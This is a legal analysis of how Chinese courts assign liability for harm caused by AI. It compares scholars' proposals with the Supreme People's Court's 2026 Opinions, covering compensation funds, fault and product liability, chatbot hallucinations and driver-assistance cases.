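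A more radical idea is to let a fund replace liability altogether. American supporters compare self-driving cars with vaccines. After lawsuits drove vaccine producers out of the market, the United States set up a fund for people injured by vaccines, paid for by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease covered. Feng Jue doubts the comparison because a shortage of vaccines endangers public health, while a delay to self-driving cars is no great loss. Bad reactions to vaccines are also rare and fairly evenly spread, so the fund's payouts are predictable. A faulty update or a cyberattack could disable many cars in one area at once, so a fund for such accidents would tend to have far too much money or far too little.

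That problem is serious, but it affects insurance too. Feng Jue praises insurers for turning the uncertain risk of one car into a predictable cost across many, which works best when cars do not all fail together. Insurers can buy cover from other insurers against a bad year, but someone still has to fund the payouts.

Feng Jue's other, stronger reason for keeping liability is that producers who pay for accidents have much more reason to prevent them than producers who pay a fixed contribution whatever happens. Feng Jue would let producers buy insurance or set up a joint fund, as long as they remained liable to victims with all their assets. A fund might partly replace liability once the technology has matured.

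The American scheme for nuclear accidents, which Feng Jue also discusses, suggests how a fund could help before then. Operators must insure each reactor, for $450 million under rules that took effect in 2017. If that is not enough, a pool financed by all the operators pays, and if the pool runs out, Congress decides what to do. Feng Jue thinks cars on open roads are too unlike reactors for the comparison to hold, and this is surely right about the likelihood of accidents. But China could borrow the idea of a shared pool without limiting anyone's liability, so that compensation for a pedestrian hurt in a mass failure would not depend on one taxi company's solvency.

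## How do his ideas compare with Chinese law and debate today?

China has no dedicated AI law, so its judges apply older statutes to harm caused by AI. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court gave them national guidance for the first time, in *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinions on the lawful adjudication of disputes involving AI"). The document's 24 articles cover topics including deepfakes, chatbots, copyright and self-driving cars.

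The court and Wu agree on legal personality. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the Opinions do not treat AI as a legal actor, and responsibility stays with the people and companies that develop, provide or use it. The scholars who report Wu's view do not describe any rule of his that could be compared with the rest of the Opinions.

The agreement also does not show that Wu influenced the court. Jiang (2026), *技术不是“免责牌”*, describes the drafting in the court's newspaper. A group set up in 2025 studied judges' questions, earlier cases and foreign law, and consulted local courts, companies, scholars and government departments. Jiang names no scholar, and Feng Jie, Wang, and Ning and Li had all reached the same conclusion as Wu about today's machines.

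The Opinions do not create new law. Zhao classes them as a judicial policy document, which has less legal force than a statute or a formal judicial interpretation. A Chinese judge may use such a document to explain a decision but has to base the decision on a source with more force. In practice, lower courts will probably follow the Opinions closely.

### Fault as the general rule

Article 3 repeats the Civil Code's default rule: liability for harm caused through AI depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. It adds a list of things for a court to weigh when it decides whether someone was at fault:

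- the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, its potential risks and how widely they could spread;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

The list doesn't specify whether each factor makes fault more or less likely. If a robot arm is highly autonomous, its user has less control and so perhaps less fault, but the developer who released it may have needed to take more care. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, an otherwise favorable commentary, Fang (2026) complains that the standard for fault is still hard to apply.

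Article 3 matters most for a designer who writes the arm's software but neither makes nor sells the arm. Ning and Li wanted such designers to be strictly liable for defects. It seems an injured worker would now have to prove that the designer was careless, unless a court accepts that the designer produced part of the arm.

Zhao reports that the court chose a fault rule because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University gave much the same defence in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a state television programme. But the industry is no longer small. Jiang puts the size of China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. If the industry needs support, the state could pay for it, whereas under a fault rule the cost falls on people who are injured by AI and can't prove carelessness.

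### When is an AI system a product?

The fault rule does not cover all AI systems, because the statutes on product liability still apply. *规则转译* (Sun, 2026), a commentary by a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains that the court distinguished AI with a physical carrier from generative AI. The first kind, which includes self-driving cars, falls under product liability. The second mainly produces digital information and normally falls under the fault rule.

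The worker with the broken shoulder therefore need not prove that anyone was careless. To decide whether the robot arm was defective, a court would consider its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn, and how much control the user had over it. Although this test takes learning into account, it doesn't settle the producer's argument that the arm became dangerous only after delivery.

Courts had already begun to apply the idea of unreasonable danger to automated systems. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, discuss two disputes over automatic emergency braking. In one, the court found an electric car defective. In the other, the intermediate court in Taizhou, Jiangsu, found that the system could not detect certain targets in some situations, but that the user manual clearly warned of this. It held that a technical limit clearly disclosed to users was not an unreasonable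 danger, so the car had no defect.

That reasoning works for a driver who has the manual and can brake, but it works badly for a pedestrian, who has never seen the manual and can't do anything about the limit it describes. If courts apply the Taizhou approach to injured outsiders, a producer could protect itself from their claims by warning the driver.

The Opinions help victims more with evidence. Sun describes a rule that if a party holds electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand it over, the court may presume that the other side's claim about the data is true. Suppose the producer has kept the version of the model that was controlling the arm when it swung in the ninth month. If the producer refuses to let an expert test that version, it risks a finding that the test would have gone against it.

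Both possibilities depend on someone having kept the version. If an ordinary update has overwritten it, the producer has nothing to withhold. Ning and Li's reversed burden of proof would cover this case. So would a duty to keep each version for some years, which producers would find easier to accept.

The court went further on copyright. China Youth Daily reported from the press conference that a copyright owner need only produce initial evidence that the AI generated the disputed work and that it is substantially similar to the original. A developer who denies infringement must then give evidence about the training data, the training process and how the model works. The court explained that AI is complex and opaque and that outsiders cannot get this evidence. The same is true of the robot arm, but Sun reports no similar rule for injuries.

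According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a summary in the court's newspaper, a court may excuse an open-source developer who gives code modules away free and has publicly explained their functions and safety risks. Shen Weixing defends this, arguing that such developers earn nothing from the code and can't control how others use it. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, the 2024 paper on updating product liability, says a separate open-source defence is unnecessary.

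The rule may never affect the worker, because the court placed it among the articles on intellectual property. Even if it covered injuries, the arm's producer, which chose the free module, should remain liable for a defective arm. The exemption would matter much more if the producer were bankrupt and the worker had nobody else to sue.

### Chatbots and false answers

Chatbots like today's did not exist when Wu wrote in 2017, and they cause a different kind of harm. A chatbot may invent a crime and attribute it to a real person, or give its user a false answer. Engineers call such inventions "hallucinations".

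Article 7 of the Opinions covers output that damages someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. The victim notifies the provider, with initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider is liable for the harm if it then fails to take prompt measures, such as stopping the chatbot from generating the content. A user who maliciously prompted the chatbot to produce the content is also liable.

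The court borrowed this rule from the law on websites, where a platform that removes unlawful posts after notice can avoid liability. Sun explains that the court had to change the rule because a defamatory post has a web address that the victim can give to the platform, while a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it. The victim therefore needn't supply an address, and the provider may have to block certain instructions instead of deleting a page.

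Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, justified waiting until notice on the grounds that output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt, and that there is far too much of it for a provider to predict and check (Cheng 2026, *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*). This argument is persuasive for any single answer but less so for patterns, because a provider can test in advance whether its model tends to invent crimes when users ask about people by name.

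The court's judicial committee seems to have recognized the problem. Jiang reports that it did not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, under which a provider that knows or should know about a user's infringement and does nothing shares liability with the user. The Opinions contain no separate article on this. Article 1197 concerns infringements by users, so it fits harm caused by malicious prompts better than harm from false information fabricated by the chatbot itself.

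A false answer that harms only the person who asked for it falls under the general rule on fault. The Hangzhou Internet Court decided such a case on 29 December 2025. A user asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in Hangzhou. The user sued the chatbot's provider there for 9,999 yuan.

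The court held that the promise did not bind the company. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* explains that the judges thought such output was too uncertain for anyone to reasonably rely on as the company's own commitment. The ruling is consistent with Wu's denial of legal personality to AI and extends it to contract law, since a chatbot without legal personality can neither owe money nor make a binding promise to pay it.

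The user's product liability argument also failed. The court classed the application as a service under China's 2023 rules on generative AI. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no single purpose against which its quality can be tested, that its answers are not usually very dangerous, and that the provider cannot foresee or control all of them. The remaining question was whether the provider was at fault. The provider had to block unlawful content, warn users clearly that answers might be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to make them more reliable. The court dismissed the claim because it found that the provider had met these duties and that the user had not proved any real loss.

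The result is surely right, but the case was easy. Anyone can check where a university has its campuses, and the user lost little or nothing. A false answer about a medicine's dose could kill someone, and it would be troubling if a general warning and the industry's usual methods were enough there too. Sun argues that high-risk uses such as medicine call for more care from the provider, though still under the fault rule. But Jiang mentions another case, in which a court held a provider liable after its AI made up a criminal charge.

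### Cars that help the driver

Most disputes over cars that reach Chinese courts concern driver assistance. Drivers complain that some systems switch themselves off a second before a crash, which leaves the human formally in control. Liu Xi, a reporter for *National Business Daily*, suggested that the Opinions might end this way of shifting blame.

The Opinions probably do less than that. If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver together cause an injury, the victim may claim against the driver and the producer or seller in the same case. Shen Weixing explains that under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can work out the shares. If the loss were 300,000 yuan and the shares were unclear, the driver and the producer would owe 150,000 each. But the victim must still prove a defect to get anything from the producer,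 and a late handover does not automatically count as one.

Drivers' own duties have not been reduced. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case on dangerous driving, a criminal offence. Under it, a driver who switches on an assistance system is still the driver, even after leaving the driver's seat, as Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports.

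For automated driving, the Opinions mostly refer judges back to the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, so a pedestrian's claim starts from the same rules as before. The main improvement is again in evidence, since a court may order producers, sellers or operators to hand over true and complete records of what the system did. Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher quoted by Liu Xi, would also shift more of the burden of proof to the side with more information.

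The court also said that a company is liable to consumers if it misleads them about a car's level of automation or its abilities. This rule protects buyers, so a pedestrian can't easily use it. But in a pedestrian's case, a court could still consider how the car was advertised when it divides responsibility, because a driver who believed an advertisement for "automated driving" may have stopped watching the road.

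Two other changes may matter more than the Opinions. The first is a compulsory national standard for driver assistance, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A victim could then prove a defect by showing that the car breached the standard, without having to argue about how the software should have worked.

The legislature is also revising the Road Traffic Safety Law. Liu Xi reports that under a draft it first considered on 25 August 2026, the carmaker or importer would be held responsible for traffic offences that a car commits while driving itself. A car with only driver assistance would be treated as an ordinary car. The provision covers offences, not compensation. But if national law held the carmaker responsible when a self-driving car runs a red light, it would be harder to argue that nobody on the vehicle's side was at fault when the same car hits a pedestrian.

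### Should the law treat software as a product?

Sun's line between physical machines and digital information is easy for judges to apply, but it treats similar cases differently. Suppose one company builds a model into an insulin pump, and another sells the same model as a phone app that tells patients how much insulin to inject. Both recommend ten times the right dose. The mistake and the injury are the same, but the patient with the pump can use product liability, while the patient with the app has to prove that the provider was careless.

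*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* rejects this line. It argues that tangibility doesn't decide whether something is a product, that the information an AI system produces can itself be one, and that lawyers should separate products from services type by type. On this view, the insulin app could well be a product while the Hangzhou chatbot remained a service. The app has one purpose, and a doctor can check the dose, so the Hangzhou court's reasons for refusing product liability mostly don't apply to it. This seems the better approach, though it would produce more disputes over borderline cases than the Supreme People's Court's.

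Hong Wu's 2026 argument for fault-based liability leads in the opposite direction, because a court would also consider the conduct of a patient who ignored a warning or a clinic that chose a cheap app. The Opinions take a position close to this one on software but keep product liability for machines. Hong Wu's paper and the Opinions appeared in the same year, but their similarity doesn't show that either influenced the other.

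Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University, argued in 2025 for rebuilding tort law around deterrence, which means using liability to give people a reason to prevent harm. Suppose an extra safety check on the app would cost 1 million yuan a year and prevent 20 injuries of 100,000 yuan each. Under strict liability, the provider would pay for the check because it would save 2 million yuan in compensation. Under a fault rule that requires only the industry's usual methods, the provider could skip the check if no rival runs it, and patients would bear the 2 million yuan in losses.

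Even under a fault rule, a judge could find the provider careless for skipping a cheap and effective check that no rival used, because Article 3 tells courts to consider what was technically possible. The provider would then have the same reason to run the check as under strict liability. But the patient would first have to find out that the check existed and what it cost, and the provider holds that information. Deterrence is therefore a fairly strong reason for strict liability where the provider holds most of the information, and a weaker one where the user's own choices cause most of the harm.

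Only the legislature can settle this. A group led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Other scholars followed with their own draft in 2024, but neither has become law. The national five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for work on rules about the responsibilities of developers, operators and users, which suggests that the government still considers the question open.

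*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* recommends that the legislature draft an AI law and revise the Product Quality Law at the same time. Otherwise, an AI law might classify the insulin app as a product while the Product Quality Law still had no rules for software that learns.
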